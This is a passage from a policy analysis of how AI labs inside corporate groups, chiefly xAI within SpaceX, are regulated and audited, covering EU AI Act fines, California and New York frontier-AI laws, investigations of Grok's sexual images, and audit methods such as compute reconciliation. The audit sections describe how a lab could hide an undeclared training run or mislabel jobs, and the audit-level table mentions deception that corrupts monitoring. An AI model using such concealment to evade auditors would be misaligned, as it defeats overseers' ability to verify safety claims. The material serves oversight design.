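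A second company can have duties at the same time. The Act treats a finished product, such as a chatbot, as an "AI system", separate from the model inside it. X could therefore be the provider of a system while xAI remained the provider of the model. An overseer should ask for the names of both providers and the contract that sets out which company holds the technical documents.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act is unclear on whether this means the provider's own turnover or the group's. The table compares three readings, using 2025 revenue.

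| Reading | Turnover that sets the maximum | Maximum for xAI | Who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | SpaceX's AI segment, $3.2 billion | About $96 million | xAI |
| Data-protection approach | Whole group, $18.7 billion | About $561 million | xAI |
| Competition-law approach | Whole group, $18.7 billion | About $561 million | xAI and SpaceX jointly |

The AI segment includes X, so even the first figure is probably too high for xAI alone. A fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which will be much larger.

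The AI Act's wording favours basing the maximum fine on the provider's own turnover rather than the group's. The article on general-purpose models refers to providers and "their" turnover, whereas the article on most other breaches refers to an undertaking's turnover. Under the GDPR, the Court of Justice has accepted a maximum based on group-wide turnover, most clearly in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). But the GDPR's preamble, unlike the AI Act's, expressly adopts the competition-law meaning of "undertaking".

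No court has decided whether the *Akzo Nobel* presumption applies to the AI Act. The Commission has an institutional reason to argue that it does, because it has already taken that view of the DSA. The X cases will be the best early guide. Even if the Commission wins them, the question will remain open, because the AI Act defines "provider" more precisely than the DSA does.

### What California and New York require

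California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no equivalent of the undertaking. Their duties fall on the developer alone.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and comply with it | Same |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers, by the time they deploy it; large ones add risk assessments | Same |
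| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell an authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The main penalty clause in the text published by the New York State Senate covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a report on its model, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. New York also bars private lawsuits based on the Act but leaves claims under other laws untouched, so victims could still sue for negligence.

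The duty to report on a new model depends on whether the developer is deploying it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes SB 53 as applying to a developer "deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially modified one. Under both laws, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Making it available mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Neither law specifies whether an affiliate is a third party.

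Whether Tesla is an affiliate of xAI could affect xAI's legal duties over Tesla's private testing of Grok 4.5 in June 2026. Tesla is plainly a third party if it is not an affiliate, but if it is one, xAI could argue that the model never left the group. Either way, xAI could say that Tesla was only evaluating the model, so xAI had not yet deployed it and owed no public report. That argument would fail if Tesla employees were mainly using Grok 4.5 for ordinary work.

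New York's wording gives some support to both sides. The Act has separate rules for "internal use" and requires large developers to protect unreleased weights from transfer by "internal or external parties". The legislators therefore distinguished insiders from outsiders, but they did not say which a sister company is. On the other hand, they defined "affiliate" and used the term in the revenue test, so they could easily have excluded affiliates from the meaning of "third party".

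An affiliate is better read as a third party, because each law puts its duties on one legal person and an affiliate is a separate one. Under this reading, a group would not have to publish a report for most transfers of a model between subsidiaries, because the exception for development and evaluation would cover them. New York's new office can make rules to implement the Act, so it could clarify an affiliate's status without waiting for a lawsuit.

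The opposite reading could leave a model without any report. Suppose xAI gave the weights to X, and X offered the model to the public. xAI could say that it had supplied only an affiliate, and X could say that the law did not apply to it because it had never trained a frontier model. A court would probably reject the combined argument, since xAI would have supplied the model for public use. An overseer can prevent the dispute by requiring the lab to record each transfer to an affiliate as either deployment or internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that a framework must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use, so recording a transfer as internal use would not free the lab from its duties.

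New York's Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. If Tesla's agent and Grok together caused a disaster, xAI could blame Tesla, which has no duties under the Act unless it trains a frontier model itself. But blaming an affiliate would not be a defence against penalties for breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident, because the state doesn't have to prove that those breaches caused any harm. The argument would be more useful in a negligence case, where a jury might divide responsibility between the companies.

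As of December 2026, federal law does not appear to have displaced either statute. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so displacing either statute would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and an overseer should check for both before starting a case. New York's office may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that developers can follow instead of the state's, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. Breaking the designated rule would violate New York's Act.

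### The investigations of Grok's images

The two state laws are of little help with the Grok images because they concern catastrophic risk. New York defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident of certain kinds will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Authorities therefore turned to laws on platforms, personal data and sexual images, and the defendant differed under each law.

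| Authority | Whom it named | Law | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | X Internet Unlimited Company | Online Safety Act 2023 | Open since 12 January; narrowed to illegal content in October |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI LLC | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Opened 3 February; no published decision |
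| European Commission | X, as provider of the platform | DSA | Opened 26 January; still pending on 3 December |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | X Internet Unlimited Company | GDPR | Opened in February; no published decision |
| California attorney general | xAI | State laws on sexual images and unfair competition | Sent a letter in January demanding that xAI stop; no published judgment |
| Paris prosecutor | X; summoned Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino | French criminal law | Searched X's offices in February; no published judgment |

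Ofcom's case shows how a law's scope can leave out the company that trained the model. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography, so it covers images that Grok's account posted on X. Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

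In October, Ofcom set aside the part of its case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that unverified accounts could still see some age-restricted material, and that the company fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The problem was not directly connected to Grok. Ofcom continued to investigate whether X had protected people from illegal images.

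The ICO (2026) could name both companies because data-protection law applies to whoever decides how to use personal data. Its investigation covers Grok's development and deployment, including the safeguards in the model's design. This case is therefore the most likely of the European cases in the table to establish which company made which decision. The ICO can also fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

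The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok and sent the Commission a special report before adding it to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that users later created and spread at least 23,000 such images.

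Vergnolle rejects a defence X might raise, that Grok belonged to xAI and so fell outside X's reports. Vergnolle argues from the companies' legal and technical links that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in either case. If that is right, the Commission can prove a breach without treating X and xAI as one economic unit, because X had its own duty to assess what it put on its platform. The Commission's Grok case could then survive even if X.AI Holdings won its appeal, though the appeal would still affect who has to pay.

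The French investigation began in January 2025 and did not originally concern these images. Brussels Signal's *EC interfered in elections across Europe and censors content US Republicans say* (2026) reported that by February 2026 prosecutors had widened it to include the spread of child sexual abuse material. Criminal law lets them question individuals about their own conduct without first deciding which company employed them. Vergnolle links to a March *Le Monde* report that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they proved that, it would show who controlled the decision, but it remains a suspicion.

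Private claimants and American states can choose whom to sue. The British MP Jess Asato sued only xAI, in the High Court. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok makes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes her case as a test of whether a developer is liable for images its users generate. New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX together. Suing everyone protects a claimant who does not yet know which company made the decision, and it may let the claimant demand documents from all of them. But a court can dismiss a defendant if the complaint shows only that it owned another defendant.

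### Who would pay

Britain's Online Safety Act sets out who besides the provider can be held liable for a breach, a question the EU courts still have to decide. Ofcom can make a provider's parent, a sister company or a controlling individual jointly liable if it gives them notice and a chance to respond. It could in principle use that power against SpaceX or Musk, though its published investigation names only the Dublin company.

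Griffiths (2026) says in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, that recovering fines from overseas sites with no UK assets can be particularly difficult. Ofcom also cannot ask a court to block a site merely because its owner has not paid. If the Dublin company had too few assets in Britain to cover a fine, Ofcom would have a strong reason to pursue a richer member of the group as well.

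The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) caps fines at 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Based on 2025 revenue, the cap would be about $1.1 billion for the whole SpaceX group or about $190 million for its AI segment. Which figure applies could depend on the date of the merger. In a 2014 competition case about the zip maker YKK, the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine for the period before YKK bought a subsidiary depended on the subsidiary's own turnover. If the same rule applied to the DSA, the cap for images made before February 2026 would be closer to the lower figure.

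SpaceX has started to set money aside for litigation. In August 2026 it recorded $354 million for losses that it considered probable and could estimate, MLex (2026) reported. MLex also reported that the cases behind SpaceX's legal costs include disputes over privacy, intellectual property and Grok's images. The $354 million is less than 1% of the cash SpaceX held at the end of September. It does not show that SpaceX accepts liability as a parent company, because consolidated accounts include losses that only a subsidiary owes.

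SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing warned that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery could lead to "loss of access to certain markets", which could cost more than a fine. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026) found it unclear whether a government could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. When Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, they did not block Starlink, SpaceX's most profitable business.

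## Auditing safety claims across a corporate group

An audit can find a problem while a lab still has time to fix it, whereas regulators and courts usually examine a lab after a failure. Accountants have checked dealings between affiliates for decades, and much of their method would also work for models, data and compute.

### What financial auditors must check

Related-party dealings featured prominently in the Enron and Tyco scandals, as the accounting firm Weaver notes in *What's the Risk in Related-Party Transactions?* Congress responded in 2002 with a law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB's standard on related parties is *AS 2410*.

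The auditor begins by asking managers who the company's related parties are, then tests whether their list is complete, partly by reading the minutes of board and shareholder meetings. If something suggests that managers left a party out, the auditor has to look for evidence beyond their answers, in sources such as organisation charts, executives' expense claims and whistleblower records.

The auditor also asks why the company made each deal, and why it chose a related party over an unrelated one. For deals the accounts must disclose, the auditor reads the contracts and checks whether the company followed its own approval policy or granted an exception. If a related party has given a guarantee, the auditor considers whether that party could pay. The auditor must check balances between group companies as of the same date, even if the companies' financial years differ. The auditor tells the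 board's audit committee about any undisclosed related parties, unapproved deals, or significant deals that seem to have no business purpose.

A claim in the accounts that a deal was at arm's length also needs evidence. If the auditor can't get enough and managers won't change the wording, the auditor should not give a clean opinion. The PCAOB concedes that such evidence may be hard to find for anything but routine deals, so companies have an innocent reason not to say in their accounts whether a price was fair. The rule doesn't cover claims a company makes elsewhere in a prospectus.

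British auditors, including those who check DeepMind's accounts, follow *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 550* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC's) version of an international standard. The steps are similar, but under the British standard auditors also consider whether a related party with "dominant influence" raises the risk of fraud. Managers must confirm in writing that they have disclosed every related party they know of. The FRC warns that auditors may still miss some, because managers may not know about all of them and related parties have more opportunity to collude.

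### PwC's paragraph on SpaceX

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) has audited SpaceX since 2012. In its report on the 2025 accounts, which SpaceX reproduced in its June prospectus, PwC gave a clean opinion, meaning that it found the accounts fair in all material respects. In a one-sentence section headed "Significant Transactions with Related Parties", PwC also stated that SpaceX has entered into such transactions and referred readers to a note in the accounts.

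Auditors call this an emphasis paragraph. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* lets an auditor add one to draw attention to something in the accounts, and lists significant related-party transactions as an example. PCAOB standards never require such a paragraph, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2020), so PwC chose to include it. The paragraph does not weaken the clean opinion or allege that SpaceX hid anything. It also gives no assurance that the prices were fair or that disinterested directors approved the deals.

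A "critical audit matter" would have been a stronger signal. This is a material issue that the auditor had to raise with the audit committee and found especially difficult to judge. PwC reported only one, about cost estimates for certain rocket and satellite contracts. Auditors have to discuss related parties with the committee, and SpaceX owed related parties about $4.5 billion in debt and finance leases at the end of 2025, which is probably material. PwC therefore seems to have decided that auditing these dealings did not require especially difficult judgement. It must record its reasons, and an authority with the power to demand its working papers could read that record.

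PwC's audit opinion covers the period up to 31 December 2025. Two of xAI's three leases from Valor date from 2026, and SpaceX's quarterly accounts are unaudited. The first audited accounts to cover all three leases should appear in early 2027. Even those won't show whether xAI's safety claims are true, because an auditor can approve the accounting for a chip lease without asking what the lab trained on the chips.

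### Turning the steps into a safety audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify AI developers' safety and security claims. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a developer's main product may be well controlled while an internal model, or a customised copy in a customer's data centre, is not.

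The same argument applies to a corporate group. X runs Grok for its users, SpaceX controls the data centres, and Tesla has tested at least one unreleased model, so an audit of xAI alone would miss much of what happens to its models. The table turns each financial step into a safety check.

| Financial audit | Safety audit of a group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List related parties and test the list | List every company that trains, changes, hosts or uses the lab's models | Organisation charts, hosting contracts, user accounts on the lab's systems |
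| Understand each deal's purpose | Ask why an affiliate needs a model, a dataset or a block of chips | Project plans and written requests |
| Compare balances on the same date | Compare the chip owner's records with the lab's for the same period | Job logs, repair records, electricity use |
| Test transactions | Follow data and model weights from sender to recipient | The transfer register and download logs at both companies |
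| Check approvals and exceptions | Find out who could overrule the safety team, and whether anyone did | Release decisions and the messages around them |
| Question people other than managers | Interview staff at affiliates | Data centre operators, product engineers, security staff |
| Report to the audit committee | Report to directors who can order changes | Minutes recording what they did |

To trace model weights, the auditor needs to pick some entries from the transfer register and check that each recipient holds the weights listed. The auditor also needs to search the affiliates' servers for copies that the register omits. Without that search, a lab could pass with a register that was accurate but listed only half its transfers.

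An auditor can learn more about who can overrule the safety team from the lab's last five releases than from job titles. For each release, the auditor should establish who recommended it, who approved it and who set the date, looking especially for a release that safety staff wanted to delay. If no objections were recorded in a year, the models may have been safe, or staff may have given up objecting. Interviews can help distinguish the two, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to reveal habits of cutting corners that no written policy would show.

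In interviews, staff at affiliates can answer questions that the lab's own staff can't. A data centre operator may know who ordered that another job take priority over a safety test. An engineer at Tesla would know whether the company received a copy of Grok 4.5 or only had access to it through xAI's servers. Managers should not attend these interviews, since they may have given the orders.

The auditor may need to report its findings to more than one board. SpaceX's directors can order changes at xAI and X but not at Tesla, so if the auditor found an unrecorded copy of Grok at Tesla, Tesla's directors would have to act on it.

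### How much access the auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Auditors at higher levels see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
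| 2 | Several months; compute allocation records, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models, detailed compute accounting, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

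They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for a group like SpaceX, which spent $20.7 billion on property, plant and equipment in 2025. Access and the supply of qualified auditors are more serious obstacles.

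A level 2 auditor would see compute records but could not rule out a hidden training run, because the company could omit it from them. A group audit can reduce this weakness by comparing the lab's records with those of the company that runs the chips. The comparison is most convincing when different people control the two sets of records. In xAI's case, SpaceX's management controls both, so the auditor would also need evidence from outside the group, such as electricity bills, chip makers' delivery records and confirmations from customers.

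### A hypothetical compute reconciliation

Suppose a parent company runs 200,000 chips for 90 days. That provides 432 million chip-hours (200,000 × 24 × 90). If the lab's records account for 320 million, then 112 million, about 26% of the total, are missing from the records.

The next step is to work out how large a model someone could have trained in the missing hours. Assume each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and that training achieves 35% of that speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

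112 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

The missing hours are enough for an undeclared training run above the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's and New York's laws. At 35% utilization, a run of that size takes about 79 million chip-hours, or 18% of the parent's capacity for the quarter. The result depends on the assumed utilization. At 25%, the missing hours would only just reach the threshold, and at 50% they would provide twice the operations needed to reach it.

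A gap like this is a reason to ask questions rather than assume wrongdoing, since it has several possible innocent explanations. The last column shows how many hours the auditor confirms in this example.

| Innocent explanation | Evidence that would confirm it | Million chip-hours confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 of the chips started work 45 days late | Delivery records, installation dates and electricity use | 21.6 |
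| Breakdowns and maintenance | Repair tickets and logs of unavailable machines | 26.0 |
| An outside customer rented 10,000 chips all quarter | Contract, invoices and the customer's own count of hours | 21.6 |
| An affiliate used the chips to run existing models for its users | The affiliate's request logs, matched to the machines | 24.0 |
| The lab left small or failed experiments out of its records | Job logs, saved versions of the models and interviews with researchers | 0 |
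| The two companies count hours differently | Both definitions, and a joint recount of one week | 0 |

The confirmed hours come to 93.2 million, which leaves 18.8 million unexplained. At 35% use, those hours could supply about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, or a fourth of the threshold. The auditor could report that this gap is too small to hide a run above the threshold within that quarter. But training can last longer than 90 days, and the same gap in five consecutive quarters would be large enough to hide such a run. The auditor should therefore carry unexplained hours forward from each quarter to the next.

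Failed experiments are only a partial excuse, because abandoning a large run halfway does not take a developer outside the state laws.

Even if the two totals matched perfectly, the lab could have hidden a run by describing it as something else. In this example, it would need to mislabel only a quarter of its 320 million declared hours. The auditor can test for this by sampling jobs. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, whereas answering users' questions usually takes more computing at some times of day than others. The lab could also train on chips rented from outside the group, so the auditor should check its payments to cloud providers.

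An undeclared run would not by itself prove that the lab had broken the law, because California does not require developers to announce each run. It matters more whether anyone assessed the resulting model. If nobody did, the lab's statements that it follows its own framework may be false.

### How a group audit can fail

Checking dealings between affiliates is difficult even for experienced financial auditors. The PCAOB's *Broker-Dealer Audit Focus* reports that the board's staff continue to find deficiencies in how auditors test brokers' transactions with related parties, typically their parents or affiliates. Safety auditors have less experience, and no body comparable to the PCAOB inspects their work.

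Limiting an audit to the lab is the easiest way to weaken it. An auditor could test Grok through xAI's interface and correctly find that it refuses certain requests, but that finding may not hold on X, which runs Grok with different filters. An audit of DeepMind's British company would miss the chips and staff that belong to other parts of Google.

An audit can also fail because an affiliate holds the records. xAI could truthfully tell an auditor that it has no electricity bills or repair logs if another SpaceX subsidiary keeps them. SpaceX can order its subsidiaries to cooperate, so the auditor should get SpaceX's written agreement before starting. Tesla is not a SpaceX subsidiary and would have to agree separately. Financial auditors may draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors do the same.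 In the compute example, hours that the parent refused to explain would stay in the unexplained total.

Payment is a harder problem because an auditor who depends on the parent for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the fee for the current audit doesn't depend on the result. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

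Any limit on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client should count fees from the client's whole corporate group. Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year, including $1 million from a lab and $4 million from the lab's parent for security consulting. The lab provides only 5% of the auditor's income, but the group provides 25%. At level 3, the proposal requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and this should rule out the company's parent too.

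Companies also have legitimate secrets. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and SpaceX does sensitive government work. But auditors can examine secret material on the company's premises, or a small team can see it under a strict confidentiality agreement and give the other auditors only its conclusions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets each side protect its information during an evaluation, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

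A parent may also say that it can't discuss how its customers use its chips. But the auditor only needs to know how many hours each customer used to complete the compute reconciliation. Anthropic could confirm its hours in SpaceX's data centres without revealing what it trained there.

### What current rules require

California does not require an independent safety audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

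Several weaker provisions survived. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by reporting that none were. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may remove trade secrets and security information from published documents, but they must explain the type of redaction and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it.

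SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work at the developer involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Staff at an affiliate also appear to be excluded, because the developer does not employ them. Other employment laws may protect them, but an auditor shouldn't promise SB 53 protection to a SpaceX data centre operator or a Tesla engineer.

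The EU comes closer to requiring outside scrutiny. Under the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, independent external evaluators must test the most advanced models. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A developer can skip this evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

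Even without an exception, these evaluators test a model and do not audit a corporate group. The code does, however, require a developer's framework to describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A regulator could use this description to ask whether anyone at SpaceX can overrule the people xAI names. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including external evaluations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

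The public will see much less. According to an analysis of the safety chapter by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers only have to publish summaries under limited conditions. They also decide what level of risk is acceptable, although they must do so in advance.

### Who has signed the EU code

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show it another way. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole code and one company, xAI, that had signed only the safety chapter.

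| Company | Position on the list | What it means for the group |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety chapter only | SpaceX, X and Tesla are not listed |
| Google | Whole code | Neither Alphabet nor DeepMind is listed separately |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Whole code | Amazon's and Microsoft's signatures do not cover the labs they invest in, which signed for themselves |
| Meta | Not listed | It said in July 2025 that it would not sign, as CSET reported |
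| Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | Not listed | Each must show compliance another way for any model the Act covers |

The European Commission lists the signatories by their everyday names, which often don't identify a legal entity. "Google" could mean the American company or one of its European subsidiaries, and several companies have xAI in their name. The signed forms should settle this, so an overseer should ask the AI Office which company signed each one. For xAI, the overseer should then check whether the company that signed also published the framework, which xAI LLC did, and places Grok on the European market. If more than one company is involved, xAI should confirm in writing which of them will appoint the external evaluators and give them access to the model.

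## Choosing rules for dealings between a lab and its affiliates

xAI's signature on the EU code does not bind SpaceX, and neither California nor New York restricts what a lab and its parent may arrange between themselves. Regulators in older industries do impose such restrictions. US law limits a bank's dealings with its affiliates, insurers have to report theirs in advance, utilities' affiliates must open their books, and South Korea polices dealings inside large business groups in almost every industry.

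These rules all protect someone's money. An AI rule would instead have to protect a lab's safety decisions from its owner and the public from the lab's models, and a rule that works for banks may do neither.

### Limits on banks

A bank's owner may be tempted to use depositors' money to prop up another of its businesses. Congress restricted this in 1933 through section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, plus some other dealings such as buying its assets or guaranteeing its debts, can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital, or 20% for all affiliates together. Affiliates must also provide collateral, and the amount required can be as high as 130% of the loan. Section 23B, added in 1987, requires terms at least as good for the bank as those unconnected companies would have agreed to.

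A bank's capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the 10% limit, the bank would lose at most a tenth of that capital if an affiliate repaid nothing.

Banks have sometimes breached these limits, and regulators have sometimes waived them. Hamilton National Bank of Chattanooga failed in 1976 after it took on bad property loans from a mortgage company in the same group, in breach of section 23A. In August 2007, as credit markets seized up, the Federal Reserve granted exemptions that let Citibank and Bank of America each lend up to $25 billion to customers of their groups' securities firms. The legal scholar Saule Omarova found in *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank* (2011) that the Federal Reserve had granted such exemptions routinely, most generously during the financial crisis. Congress has since given the federal deposit insurer a chance to object to them. An AI regulator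 would face similar pressure to waive a limit when a lab was in trouble.

### Notice in insurance

An insurer collects premiums long before it pays claims, which gives its owner time to move the money elsewhere. State laws, mostly based on a model text from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, require an insurer in a group to register with its regulator and describe the group. The insurer must also notify the regulator, usually 30 days ahead, of large loans, guarantees and asset sales involving affiliates, and the regulator can object before the deal goes ahead. For a life insurer, "large" generally means at least 3% of its assets.

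An insurer must give notice of any agreement for an affiliate to manage it or provide services to it, whatever the agreement's size. This rule would suit an AI lab, because a parent that runs the lab's models on its own servers is providing a service even if it doesn't charge for it. The association also amended its model rules in 2021 so that an insurer's records remain the insurer's property when an affiliate holds them. A lab whose parent keeps its job logs could benefit from the same protection.

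AIG's collapse in 2008 shows that notifying regulators of dealings between affiliates can achieve little on its own. The group's American life insurers lost roughly $20 billion on a securities lending programme that another AIG company ran for them. State regulators knew about the programme and had already pressed AIG to shrink it, but AIG had not shrunk it enough by the time the market fell.

### Inspection of utilities

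Most households can't choose who delivers their electricity, so a group can add an affiliate's costs to their bills without losing them as customers. Under a 2005 law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can examine the books of a utility's parent and affiliates if those books are relevant to the utility's costs. State commissions have a similar right.

The Ohio group FirstEnergy tested these powers. It paid about $60 million to an organisation controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who secured a subsidy for nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. FERC's auditors later found that the group had recorded lobbying costs in a way that could have added them to customers' bills. But FirstEnergy had withheld information about the payments from the auditors, and in 2022 it paid a penalty of about $3.9 million for doing so. Criminal investigators,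 rather than the auditors, exposed the bribery.

Inspection works best when the inspector can check the company's answers against another source. An overseer of a lab would also need different records from those a utility regulator uses. A rule copied from utility regulation would let the overseer see what the parent charged for compute, but not a message in which an executive overruled a safety test.

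### Korea's business groups

Each year, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission lists the country's largest business groups and names who controls each one, who may be an individual with only a small stake. In 2017 it named Lee Hae-jin as the head of Naver, an internet company that now develops its own AI models, although he owned less than 5% of it. Companies in the listed groups need board approval for large internal deals and must disclose them. The commission can also punish deals that unfairly enrich the controlling family.

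Families have adapted to the thresholds. When the rule on unfair deals covered listed companies in which a family held at least 30%, the family that controls Hyundai reduced its stake in the shipping company Hyundai Glovis to 29.99%. After the threshold fell to 20%, the family sold more shares and kept 19.99%, while Glovis continued to ship Hyundai's cars. The commission has also lost in court. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of its sanctions against Korean Air because the commission had not proved that the benefits to the chairman's children were unfair.

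The power to name a controller would still be useful in AI. A regulator with that power could determine whether Tesla belongs to Musk's group before a dispute arose, instead of leaving a court to decide what "control" means in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Musk could challenge the decision, but xAI would know in the meantime which dealings to report.

### What a 10% cap would do to a lab

Suppose a lab trains and runs its models on 100,000 chips, 96,000 of which belong to its parent. Copying section 23A word for word would change almost nothing for this lab, because the section limits what a bank provides to its affiliates, and here the parent is supporting the lab. A bank's parent can put as much money into the bank as it likes.

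To reduce the lab's dependence, the cap would instead have to limit the parent to supplying 10% of the lab's chips. The lab could then keep 10,000 of its parent's chips and would have to find 86,000 more elsewhere, which would cost about $1.9 billion a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the lab couldn't find them, it would shrink to about 4,444 chips, because its existing 4,000 outside chips would have to make up 90% of the total.

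Most labs in this position would ask the parent for the $1.9 billion. The parent could then stop a safety test by withholding cash instead of chips, and the lab would be no more independent. Capping the parent's cash as well would force the lab to find new investors, who may also object to delays. The lab might also have to get its chips from a competitor, as Anthropic now does from SpaceX. A lab that had to cut its computing sharply might cut safety tests first.

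The reason for the 10% figure also doesn't apply to labs. A bank can calculate how much capital it would lose if an affiliate defaulted, but a lab can't calculate how the share of its chips that comes from its parent affects the chance that it releases a dangerous model.

A protected safety budget would deal with the problem more directly. The parent could promise the safety team 5,000 chips that only the team's head can release for other work. At the same price, the parent would give up about $110 million a year in rent, roughly a seventeenth of the cost of the cap. An overseer could check the promise against the data centre's logs, which should show 10.8 million chip-hours available to the team every 90 days. The parent could still supply its oldest chips or relabel product work as safety research, so the promise should specify the type of chip and the overseer should sample the jobs.

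One part of section 23A would transfer well to AI labs. The lab could accept limits on guaranteeing its parent's debts or pledging its chips as collateral for them. Without those limits, the safety team could lose its equipment if another company in the group failed.

### What the Federal Trade Commission learned

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, for a study of dealings between labs and their backers. It can compel companies to provide information for research, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

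A year later, the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and shares of revenue, and in some cases consultation or exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Some cloud companies also received confidential technical and financial information from the labs. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change supplier. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected to the staff's discussion of possible effects on competition.

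None of these investors controlled the lab it backed under an ordinary voting test, so a rule limited to affiliates would have missed all three partnerships. The FTC's one-off study took a year, and confidentiality rules kept many contract terms out of the published report. The FTC was investigating competition, not whether a cloud company could delay a safety test or end a pause. A safety regulator with similar powers could ask for the clauses on those points and get an answer much sooner.

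### Regulating companies or models

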